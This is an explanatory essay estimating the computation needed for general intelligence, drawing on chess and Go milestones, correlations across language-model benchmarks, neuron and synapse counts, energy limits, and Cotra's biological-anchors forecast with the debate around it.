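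McDermott nevertheless judged Deep Blue unintelligent, or at most "a little bit" intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or discuss the game it had just won. He therefore answers the objection that the machine plays in the wrong way, but not Chollet's objection. A program could show that a given amount of hardware is enough for general intelligence without working as the brain does, but it would need the brain's breadth.

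### Moravec's landscape and the order in which tasks fell

Moravec accepted that chess was a narrow skill but still thought it marked a stage on the way to general intelligence. He compared growing computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills. Around 1950 it began to cover the lowlands of arithmetic and rote memorisation. By 1998 it had reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving, and he expected it to cover the peaks of locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction within another half century. Unlike the analogy of climbing a tree to reach the moon, this one implies that continued growth in computing power will eventually be enough.

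In Moravec's image of rising water, a milestone shows how far computers have advanced, but not how much computation the hardest human abilities require. Moravec based his estimate of that requirement on the retina.

Moravec's picture can be tested because his reason for the heights does not depend on what machines have done. He argued that people are good at whatever has long mattered for survival. Mitchell quotes a passage in which he described a billion years of experience encoded in the sensory and motor parts of the brain, with deliberate reasoning as "the thinnest veneer" on top. If he is right, machines should master abstract tasks before ones that rely on perception and movement.

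Computers mastered arithmetic first, followed in the 1990s by checkers, chess and EQP's proof in algebra. Later programs went much further in mathematics, including AlphaGeometry, which combines a neural network with symbolic reasoning. Household dexterity has taken far longer. In 2019 Chollet gave the example of a robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee, a kind of flexibility that even the most advanced systems arguably lacked. In 2021 Mitchell still listed housekeeping robots among the technologies that had disappointed people.

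Other cases fit less well. Go is as abstract as chess, yet it fell 19 years later, at about the same time as image classification and speech transcription, which draw on much older abilities. Moravec also placed social interaction and hand-eye coordination on peaks of similar height, but chatbots could hold a fluent written conversation well before robots could manage an ordinary kitchen. (Written conversation is only part of social interaction, so this is not a clear failure.)

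Human ability can also differ sharply between similar tasks. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a page, according to research that Chollet cites. When looking for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point, although a program following that rule does no more arithmetic than one that always goes to the nearest. If the brain can handle two such similar tasks so differently, we should not expect to guess the task fraction for chess, or for any other task, from how demanding it seems.

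In Moravec's flood metaphor, the rising water represents improving hardware, and the height of the land represents how much computation each task requires. Better programs can lower that requirement, as Hippke's experiment showed for chess, and computers mastered some tasks for this reason.

A rival explanation for the order is that AI masters tasks when developers can get enough training data. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, and the web supplies text and labelled pictures, but nobody has a comparable stock of recordings of what hands feel and do in kitchens. This explanation fits Chollet's account of skill gained through large amounts of training data, and it predicts much the same sequence as the landscape, with mathematics and conversation ahead of chores. If it is right, household dexterity could take less compute to run than a large language model and still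 arrive later. The order of milestones is therefore weak evidence about how much computation the remaining tasks need.

### Correlated abilities in people and in models

Chollet's explanation of why a person's chess skill is informative has a statistical counterpart. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The average correlation between scores on different tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single underlying score that accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test results.

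Skills at different tasks correlate across a human population because people have similar brains and similar upbringings. Chollet compares this correlation with physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to be good at swimming and sit-ups, so fitness tests would yield a general factor too. A car covers 100 metres faster than any sprinter, but its speed is no reason to expect it to swim. Likewise, Stockfish plays chess better than any human, but the correlation among humans is not evidence of what else Stockfish can do.

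In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) asked whether different abilities are correlated across language models. The published version uses scores collected in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. After removing near-duplicates from an initial 3,862 models, they compared the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge.

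| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between tests | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Variation explained by a general factor | 40 to 50% | 66% |

Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.99. With a correlation of 0.73, we would expect a model that scores two standard deviations above average on one test to score about 1.5 above average on another, compared with 0.9 to 1.0 for a person. Success at one task therefore predicted success at others better among these models than it does among people.

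Part of the difference comes from the tests. The models answered hundreds of questions on some of them without getting tired, which makes scores more reliable and raises the correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human battery. None covered spatial ability, and the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 to 0.99, so they measured nearly the same thing. But verbal tests in a standard human battery correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so similarity between tests does not seem to explain the whole difference.

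The models are less independent of one another than people are. Developers often make a new model by adjusting or merging existing ones, and the last filter for duplicates compared only names and sizes. Most language models also learn from similar collections of text. A larger or better-trained model does better at everything those collections cover, which would produce a strong general factor even if the models were not good at learning anything new. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor reflected intelligence or "achievement", which is close to Chollet's distinction. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) questions whether intelligence-style benchmarks measure anything stable.

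In the same study, a model's general score had a correlation of 0.54 with its number of parameters, which roughly determines how much compute the model needs per word when it runs. Size therefore accounted for about 29% (0.54 squared) of the variation in general ability on a straight-line fit. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Two models that need the same hardware could differ greatly in ability, presumably because their developers had trained them differently.

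### How far a milestone should shift the odds

These arguments are easier to compare if we put them in terms of probability. Take two hypotheses about G, the smallest running compute with which any program could be generally intelligent. On the low hypothesis G is at most 10^15 FLOP/s, and on the high hypothesis it is at least 10^18. Ignore the values in between. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds = old odds × P(milestone if low) ÷ P(milestone if high)

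where P stands for probability. A milestone favours the low hypothesis only if it was more likely on that hypothesis than on the other. How impressive it looks doesn't enter into the calculation.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose we start by giving the low hypothesis a probability of 50%, and consider what might happen over the next ten years.

| What happens | P if low | P if high | Ratio | New probability of low |
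|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specialised engine beats the world champion at a board game | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% |
| One system on 10^15 FLOP/s learns many unrelated, unfamiliar tasks from a few examples each | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% |
| One system on 10^15 FLOP/s does many unrelated tasks after vast training on each | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 67% |

The engine barely changes the odds because clever programmers could write it on either hypothesis. This is the first-step fallacy in numbers, since early successes are likely whether the goal is near or far. The second system changes them a great deal, because if general intelligence needed a thousand times more computation, we would not expect a machine of this size to learn so broadly. In the third row the developers have bought the skills with data, which they might manage on either hypothesis, so the ratio falls. (If a system met the full definition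 of general intelligence on 10^15 FLOP/s, there would be no need for odds, because that would prove the low hypothesis.)

Ten narrow milestones may provide little more evidence than one. If they were independent, each with a ratio of 1.06, they would together raise the probability to about 64%. But real milestones share causes, such as faster chips and better training methods. Researchers also choose tasks that look feasible on the machines they have, as Hanson pointed out to Moravec. With thousands of tasks to choose from, they will solve some in any decade, whichever hypothesis is true.

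A narrow milestone can be strong evidence against a hypothesis under which it was very unlikely. In the 1970s many people thought that chess required the whole range of rational thought. If so, a program that could beat the world champion but do nothing else should have been nearly impossible. Deep Blue was such a program, so it was strong evidence against that belief. It was weak evidence about G, the amount of computation general intelligence requires, because a way to play chess well with little computation is compatible with almost any value of G.

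The ratio should be higher for language models than for a chess engine, because a language model that scores well on one written test is more likely to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac measured this correlation across twelve tasks, but it doesn't show that a high score makes success more likely on very different tasks, such as household chores.

Anyone who would raise the probability of the low hypothesis from 50% to 86% if the system in the second row appeared must lower it if the system does not appear. The probability of its not appearing is 0.70 under the low hypothesis and 0.95 under the alternative, a ratio of 0.74, which lowers the low hypothesis from 50% to 42%. This change is smaller than the rise to 86% because failure was likely under both hypotheses. Sufficient hardware is useless until someone finds the program, so the harder the program is to find, the less we can infer about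 the hardware from a decade without it.

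## Estimates from the brain's neurons, synapses and energy use

The human brain is the only known system with general intelligence, so an estimate based on the whole brain doesn't have to assume that the tasks machines have mastered resemble those they haven't. If a computer could copy how the brain works, the computation it used would be enough for general intelligence, though less might also be enough.

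Christiano expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are nearly as efficient as possible and use most of its resources. If so, a machine that had to do those tasks would need about as much computation as the brain performs. Carlsmith reported this view but did not investigate it. A philosopher by training, he wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists.

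### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith gave the most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's working parts. Chemical processes inside a neuron can affect a person's behaviour only if they change the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model therefore has to reproduce the signals, but it can summarise or omit much of the chemistry.

Most of these signals are spikes arriving at synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so Carlsmith's firing rates give

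10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

Many earlier estimates assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per second. Electrodes may pick up active neurons more often than quiet ones, so Carlsmith relied mainly on energy use. He cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that the average neuron in the cortex fires 0.16 times a second. Assumptions that understate the energy each spike uses raise this only to 0.94. At 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body.

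The simplest model needs one FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse. The spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, so a program only has to add two numbers. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, since most estimates of the information in a synapse's strength are around five bits or less. His high figure was 100 FLOP per spike, which covers another researcher's estimate of 40 FLOP for modeling how a spike's effect builds up and fades, and leaves some margin for unidentified complications. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, the computation for synapses comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

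This calculation counts computation only when a synapse receives a spike. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

Synapses also change in strength as a person learns. Some changes, such as the growth of new synapses, are too rare to add much computation. Others happen within milliseconds, and nobody knows what rule the brain follows. Carlsmith used machine learning as a rough guide. The standard training method traces how each connection in a neural network contributed to an error and then adjusts it, which takes about twice as much computation as running the network without learning. Three of his experts favoured a figure in this range for the brain. It is also consistent with how the cortex uses energy, since more than half goes to ordinary signalling and the rest to learning and everything else. Carlsmith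 also allowed up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, and his overall range stayed at 10^13 to 10^17.

The brain also signals through chemicals that spread through the tissue, electric fields, and cells other than neurons. Carlsmith guessed that these add little to the computation required, since they are mostly slower, less precise or less common than spikes. He said he was largely deferring to neuroscientists, whose views might reflect what their instruments can measure.

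### What a single neuron computes

A neuron has thousands of synapses, so one might expect its decision whether to fire to take little computation by comparison. But a model may have to make that decision at every time step, while the average synapse receives at most about one spike a second. Carlsmith compared several models of a neuron:

| Model | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
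|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, as in an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model of a spiking neuron | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Seven-layer neural network | 10^7 | 1 ms | 10^21 |

He considered Izhikevich's model a reasonable default and the Hodgkin-Huxley model more detailed than necessary. The last row comes from a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one type of cortical neuron and needed seven layers to match it millisecond by millisecond. Carlsmith calculated that running this network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron, or 2 × 10^21 for the whole brain.

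Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor. When the researchers removed its effects from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could match the neuron. If real neurons use this receptor for complicated calculations, Carlsmith's range is far too low. But a large network may be an inefficient way to imitate something much simpler, and the researchers thought a smaller one might work. Their network also had to reproduce voltages and individual spikes very precisely, and nobody knows whether the brain's abilities depend on such precision.

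Even if predicting a neuron takes a large network, the neuron can't necessarily do everything the network can. Carlsmith pointed out that a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test: teaching a living neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figure, but Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

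Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave a reason to expect neurons to need less computation. A neuron receives most of its input through dendrites, branches that can process signals before passing them on. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each, then applies a threshold or similar operation that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each do this with 100 inputs, and the cell body combines the results in the same way, the total rises only to 1,120. Because the branches form a tree, there can be no more of these 10-FLOP operations than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

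This limit applies within a single time step. If the branches must compute every millisecond, while synapses compute only when a spike arrives, a hundred branches per neuron could multiply the total by a hundred. Carlsmith thought dendrites were probably the largest source of uncertainty about firing decisions.

The retina provides some further evidence for high figures. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith estimated that the networks trained to predict retinal neurons would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, or 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s when scaled up to the brain. These numbers are very uncertain, and they again measure the computation needed to imitate neurons with networks that nobody has shown to be efficient. Such results make very high requirements more plausible, but they are weak grounds for raising the middle of the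 range.

### How much detail to copy

Every count of the brain's activity depends on a choice of what to count. Sandberg and Bostrom set out the options in their 2008 study of whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain in software. Carlsmith reports these figures from it:

| What the program simulates | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10^18 |
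| The chemistry of metabolism | 10^25 |
| The states of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants thought the level of detail required lay between spiking neurons and metabolism. The participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists. A faithful copy of a particular person's brain might also need more detail than a machine that only has to perform the same tasks.

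Bostrom had made a simpler estimate in the late 1990s. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and 100 signals per second at each synapse, with each signal carrying five bits. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same calculation would give between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15.

Carlsmith found nine published estimates that multiply synapses by firing rates in this way, ranging from about 10^12 to 10^17. They differ mainly in their figures for synapses and spikes. They are not independent evidence, because all nine would be wrong if counting spikes is the wrong approach.

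Carlsmith showed how wrong such a count can be by applying it to a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14, or 200,000 times less. An estimate based on synapses could be too high for the same reason, since many synapses may work together on what a computer would do in one operation. Recordings from networks of thousands of neurons suggest that about ten variables can describe much of their combined activity. Carlsmith wrote that he would have investigated this possibility first if he had had more time.

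But a simple model can leave out something essential. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Researchers could not measure enough about what each neuron did, which seemed to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. They have the same measurement problem with nearly every neuron in the human brain.

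### Limits from energy and communication

Two other methods depend less on how neurons work. The limit method starts from the brain's power consumption, which is about 20 watts. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release at least k × T × ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain can therefore erase at most

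20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) = 7 × 10^21 bits per second

An ordinary 8-bit FLOP combines two numbers into one, which erases at least 8 bits. A computer with the brain's power supply and temperature could therefore perform at most about 10^21 FLOPs per second. The most efficient circuit designs Carlsmith found for 8-bit multiplication erase 512 bits each time, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19.

However, the brain may not do anything like a FLOP. A calculation that keeps enough information to recover its inputs need not erase any bits, so in principle a brain could do an enormous amount of computation within this limit. Several of Carlsmith's experts still thought that a computer would need far fewer FLOP/s than the maximum number of bits the brain could erase per second. One of them, Jess Riedel, observed that perception has to throw away a great deal of information, as when the brain uses the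 trillions of photons reaching the eye to decide whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right.

The brain also seems to use well above the minimum energy. A typical spike in the cortex dissipates 10^10 to 10^11 times kT, the basic unit in Landauer's formula, according to Carlsmith's report. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that much of this energy goes to carrying signals along nerve fibres rather than to computing. Landauer's limit is therefore useful mainly for casting doubt on very high estimates, such as those for simulating individual molecules.

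AI Impacts used the communication method to estimate 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s from the speed at which neurons pass messages. Carlsmith thought the approach promising but had not checked the numbers.

Taking the methods together, he judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software. He put the chance that a machine needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. These are personal judgements, and he warned that the experts who agreed to speak to him may have leaned towards low figures. He found the arguments for going below his range stronger than those for going above it. Engineers have more freedom than evolution, which was limited to slow, unreliable parts and tight limits on size and energy, and could never redesign the brain from scratch.

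### Byrnes's case for a single gaming card

Byrnes argued for a lower figure. In January 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed. He required the AI to be as good at inventing new science as the mathematician John von Neumann. But he also assumed that researchers would have had three years to make the AI efficient after learning how to build it.

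He started from Carlsmith's count of spikes and lowered it. He argued that the brain probably has closer to 10^14 synapses than 10^15, because only some types of neuron have thousands of synapses each. He also preferred a firing rate near 0.1 spikes per second, and settled on 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second. He thought one FLOP for each was plenty. In one model of the cortex that he finds plausible, clusters of synapses perform little more than the logical operations AND and OR, which would take even less computation.

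Byrnes then argued for a further reduction, perhaps a hundredfold, because a program would not have to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. In December 2025 he added an example from video games. A programmer trying to reproduce the 1990 Super Nintendo console perfectly had struggled to do so on a 3 GHz computer, although the console ran at about 3 MHz. Programs that reproduced it just well enough to play the games had worked on 25 MHz computers in the 1990s.

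The people who wrote those programs knew what the console's chips were supposed to do, but nobody knows this for most of the brain. The discount therefore depends on discoveries that researchers have yet to make, and Byrnes said he was giving the factor of 100 without justification. He called 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound, and the card is rated at 8.3 × 10^13. With the full discount, his count of spikes would come to 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, and the card would have about 80 to 800 times the necessary power. Without any discount, the card would roughly match his highest count but have only about a twelfth of Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s.

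Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has made stronger claims. He said he would not be surprised if people could eventually get general AI to run on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years. He thought a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes knew of no written argument for the 286 claim, and he found plausible the objection that the chip is too slow to do even a few operations on each pixel of live video.

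### How much the brain stores

The gaming card compares less well with the brain on memory than on speed. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, which is about one byte for each of its 10^14 synapses, and the card has 24 gigabytes. Byrnes answered that the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests.

He compared it with GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that he thought could be compressed to about 100 gigabytes. He guessed that GPT-3 holds a hundred times as much knowledge of vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on as any person, so a person would hold about one gigabyte of it. If this knowledge takes up a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes, or roughly a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, he calculated that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10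 gigabytes.

A brain might need many synapses for each bit. A synapse calculates as well as stores, so a fact used in a thousand calculations might need a thousand synapses. The visual cortex probably also needs a separate edge detector for each part of the visual field, while a program can reuse one, as AlphaZero's network reuses its parameters across the chessboard.

A reader pointed to Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, including telephone directories. At a megabyte per book, that is 9 gigabytes, nearly the whole allowance. In June 2024 Byrnes said he was more comfortable with an upper limit of 100 gigabytes. That much data would not fit in the card's memory, but he kept his original probabilities, partly because he expected researchers to find ways around memory limits.

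Another reader thought that the comparison with GPT-3 assumed its conclusion, because it treats a language model of that time as already having all the information that human-level language requires. How much information that takes is the hardest part of the question. Byrnes replied that people's main advantage over such models was the ability to work out how to do something unfamiliar, rather than stored knowledge. He later accepted that learning may need far more capacity than the knowledge it produces, since a brain might have to keep track of a vast number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence for one builds up. He guessed that this tracking accounts for less than 1% of the brain's activity when it is using what it knows. The case for a small memory in a system that has to learn while it works depends entirely on that guess.

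### Whether the card could reach its rated speed

One commenter accepted Byrnes's count of synapses but argued that the card would be much too slow. The card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers, and most of the possible connections between neurons do not exist. The program would have to fill the gaps with zeros and multiply those too, which would raise the requirement to about 10^17 FLOP/s. The commenter also estimated that a single brain-sized model would need to fetch about 10^14 bytes per second from memory. The card can fetch 10^12, so the model would need a hundred cards.

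Byrnes argued in the post that a card reading 10^12 bytes per second was more than fast enough. If a person's knowledge fits in 10 gigabytes, the card can read all of it a hundred times a second. People also seem to use only a little of what they know at any moment. For example, someone might notice that a painting resembles a drawing from school only after a friend mentions it. At Byrnes's later limit of 100 gigabytes, however, the card could read everything only ten times a second.

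The commenter thought that Byrnes was confusing the amount of information with the size of an efficient program. Compressed data takes extra computation to use, and the brain may have so many synapses because they save computation. Byrnes tested the idea against GPT-3. He estimated that running it forwards and backwards once takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP. If a comparable thought uses a tenth of the cortex for 0.3 seconds, and the brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, the thought takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP, which is ten times as much as GPT-3 rather than less. Using the commenter's own figures, the two are roughly equal. We can't conclude much from either result unless a pass through GPT-3 is comparable to a thought, which Byrnes offered only as a vague analogy.

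A computer engineer who works on AI chips also expected memory to be the main constraint. He allowed one byte for each connection and calculated that a brain would need 68 terabytes, which would take about 960 data-centre chips costing $24 million in total. Byrnes objected that this assumes one simulated neuron for each real one. He thought a program might replace a hundred closely connected neurons with a single unit.

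Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a much higher requirement than Byrnes did. When he wrote his post, the median estimate from 108 of them was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for AI at human parity, five years after its first demonstration. That is 3,000 times his upper bound and would take about 3,600 of his gaming cards. He wondered whether the forecasters were assuming that algorithms would not improve much. He also noted that the Metaculus test was easier than matching von Neumann, so a huge but inefficient language model might pass it. The forecast is compatible with Carlsmith's judgement that 10^15 FLOP/s probably suffices. It concerns what developers will be using five years after the first demonstration, which could be far more than is needed, judging by the brain.

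The table lists the main estimates by method, including the earlier ones that scale up from parts of the brain.

| Method | Source | FLOP/s | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina compared with vision programs | Moravec | 3 × 10^13 to 10^14 | Enough, if the rest of the brain is like the retina |
| Single tasks matched to parts of the brain | Drexler | 10^12 to 10^14 | The brain's capacity, if the task fractions are right |
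| Image recognition matched to the visual cortex | Carlsmith | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | The same, with allowances for quality |
| Networks that predict retinal neurons | Carlsmith | 10^16 to 10^20 | Cost of imitating neurons, scaled up |
| Spikes, firing decisions and learning | Carlsmith | 10^13 to 10^17 | Enough, if simple models of neurons are adequate |
| Spikes at 100 per second | Bostrom | 10^17 | Operations, with a firing rate that is probably too high |
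| Lower count of spikes | Byrnes | 10^14 | Upper bound for an efficient program |
| Network imitating one neuron, times 10^11 | Beniaguev and colleagues' network, scaled up by Carlsmith | 2 × 10^21 | Enough for firing decisions, if the simulated neuron is realistic |
| Emulation of spiking neurons | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^18 | Cost of a copy at that level of detail |
| Emulation of single molecules | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^43 | Cost of a copy at that level of detail |
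| Communication between neurons | AI Impacts | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | The brain's capacity, if it has the same balance as a computer |
| Energy limit | Carlsmith | 10^19 to 10^21 | Most 8-bit FLOP/s that 20 watts could support at body temperature |
| Forecast, early 2023 | Metaculus | 3 × 10^17 | Median for human-parity AI five years after its first demonstration |

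## Evidence from training runs and scaling laws

The brain estimates so far concern running compute. To compare a brain with a training run, we can multiply its speed by the time a person takes to learn. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough to match the brain. If a person reaches peak productivity after about a billion seconds, or 32 years, the total is

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

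Cotra (2020) used this figure as one starting point for *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a forecast she wrote at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would put the lifetime total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

The image, speech and translation networks that Drexler used took only 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP to train, but large language models have long since passed the lifetime mark. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 lifetimes, and that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 (2025), took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 lifetimes.

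Developers rarely publish how much computation their training runs use, so outsiders have to infer it. Epoch AI derived 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from a remark that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and thinks the true value could be between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26. It calls its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 speculative. In mid-2026 it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. A forum essay, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a newer model, which its author, an outsider, guesses is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

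Researchers disagree about whether any of these models is generally intelligent. If none is, 10^24 FLOP was not enough with the methods and data developers used, and in Grok 4's case, neither was 10^26 FLOP, the top of the lifetime range. A different learning method might need less. People become generally intelligent in one lifetime, so if Carlsmith's range is right, some method does it with 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, helped by whatever evolution built in beforehand. The models' shortfall would then be due to their learning method.

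### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra asked how much computation researchers would need to train a "transformative" model with 2020 methods. She meant a model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it, which is not quite the same as general intelligence. She made six estimates, each based on a biological quantity.

Her lifetime anchor starts from 10^24 FLOP, which she multiplied by 1,000. One reason was that models need more data than people. OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, had 10,000 lifetimes of play. Another reason was Christiano's finding that human technologies tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts.

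She then raised the median again, to 10^28 FLOP. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10^23 FLOP and cost only around $1 million. She argued that if that much computation or slightly more were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have trained one.

Three neural-network anchors assume a model that runs on 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Training compute is then

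F × H × D

where F is the model's running compute, D is the number of data points, and H is the "effective horizon length". This is how long the model has to run before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, H is about a second. For learning a new profession it could be years. In her short-horizon case the median H is 32 seconds and the result implies about 3 × 10^13 data points:

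10^16 × 32 × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^31 FLOP

Her medium-horizon case has a median H of about nine hours, and her long-horizon case about a year.

The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm that performs 10^4 FLOP/s, and assumed that 10^21 of them were alive at any time. This gives

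10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP

By this count, evolution did about a hundred times as much computation every second as AlphaStar did in its whole training run. The count excludes the animals' environment, which would take more computation to simulate.

Finally, the genome anchor still assumes that the model runs on 10^16 FLOP/s, but with only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. It is based on the idea that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than whole brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly find such a compact design. She calculated that, if the anchor were right, a mouse-sized model that could learn new video games would have cost only about $2 million to train, and nobody had produced one.

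| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 20 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 20,000 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 6 million |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 60 million |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 200 billion |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 200 trillion |

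The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even 10^41 FLOP is too little. The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, and Cotra chose the weights by judgement. All the figures are based on 2020 algorithms, so better algorithms since then have reduced the multiples in the last column.

To estimate a date, Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's summary of the result gives a median of 2052 and about an 8% chance before 2030. In her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved the median to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030.

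Some of her reasons concern training compute. She had come to think that automating most AI research would be transformative in itself, and doing that takes a smaller model than automating nearly all remote work. Such a model might not have to learn new skills efficiently, in which case it wouldn't need long-horizon training. She therefore gave more weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. Her main reason was a lower bar for what counts as transformative, so her revision is weak evidence that general intelligence takes less computation than she had thought.

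### Whether the brain's figures apply to another method

Yudkowsky rejected brain-based estimates altogether in a dialogue called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy differently. He thought they use computation differently too. A machine that works by another method could need far more computation than the brain or far less, and we can't tell which from the amount the brain uses.

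His dispute with Cotra also included an example from Go, which the quotation collection *Bio Anchors* reproduces. In 2006, researchers were just learning how to train networks with many layers. With only the techniques of that year, a program using 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power would probably still not have played at professional level, since even the best Go programs from before deep neural networks reached only strong amateur level.

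Cotra partly answered the point about watts with Christiano's comparison, in which human technologies tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy in operation as their natural counterparts. This relationship is loose but better than none. However, Christiano compared existing technologies, for which people had already found workable methods. His comparison is therefore little evidence of how wasteful the first method for general intelligence will be, or whether a later one could be more efficient than the brain.

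Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with many of the specific criticisms but explained in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* why he still found the report useful. Someone can doubt every median in the table and still think it likely that 10^41 FLOP would be enough. But that limit is 200 trillion times the largest known training run, so it gives little indication of whether existing hardware is sufficient.

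Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a more favourable verdict in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Yudkowsky had expected a new paradigm to make the calculation obsolete, but Alexander saw no such shift and said AI had kept improving fairly smoothly as computation grew. He thought the forecast was too late mainly because Cotra had underestimated algorithmic progress. He also noted that the extreme anchors nearly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast.

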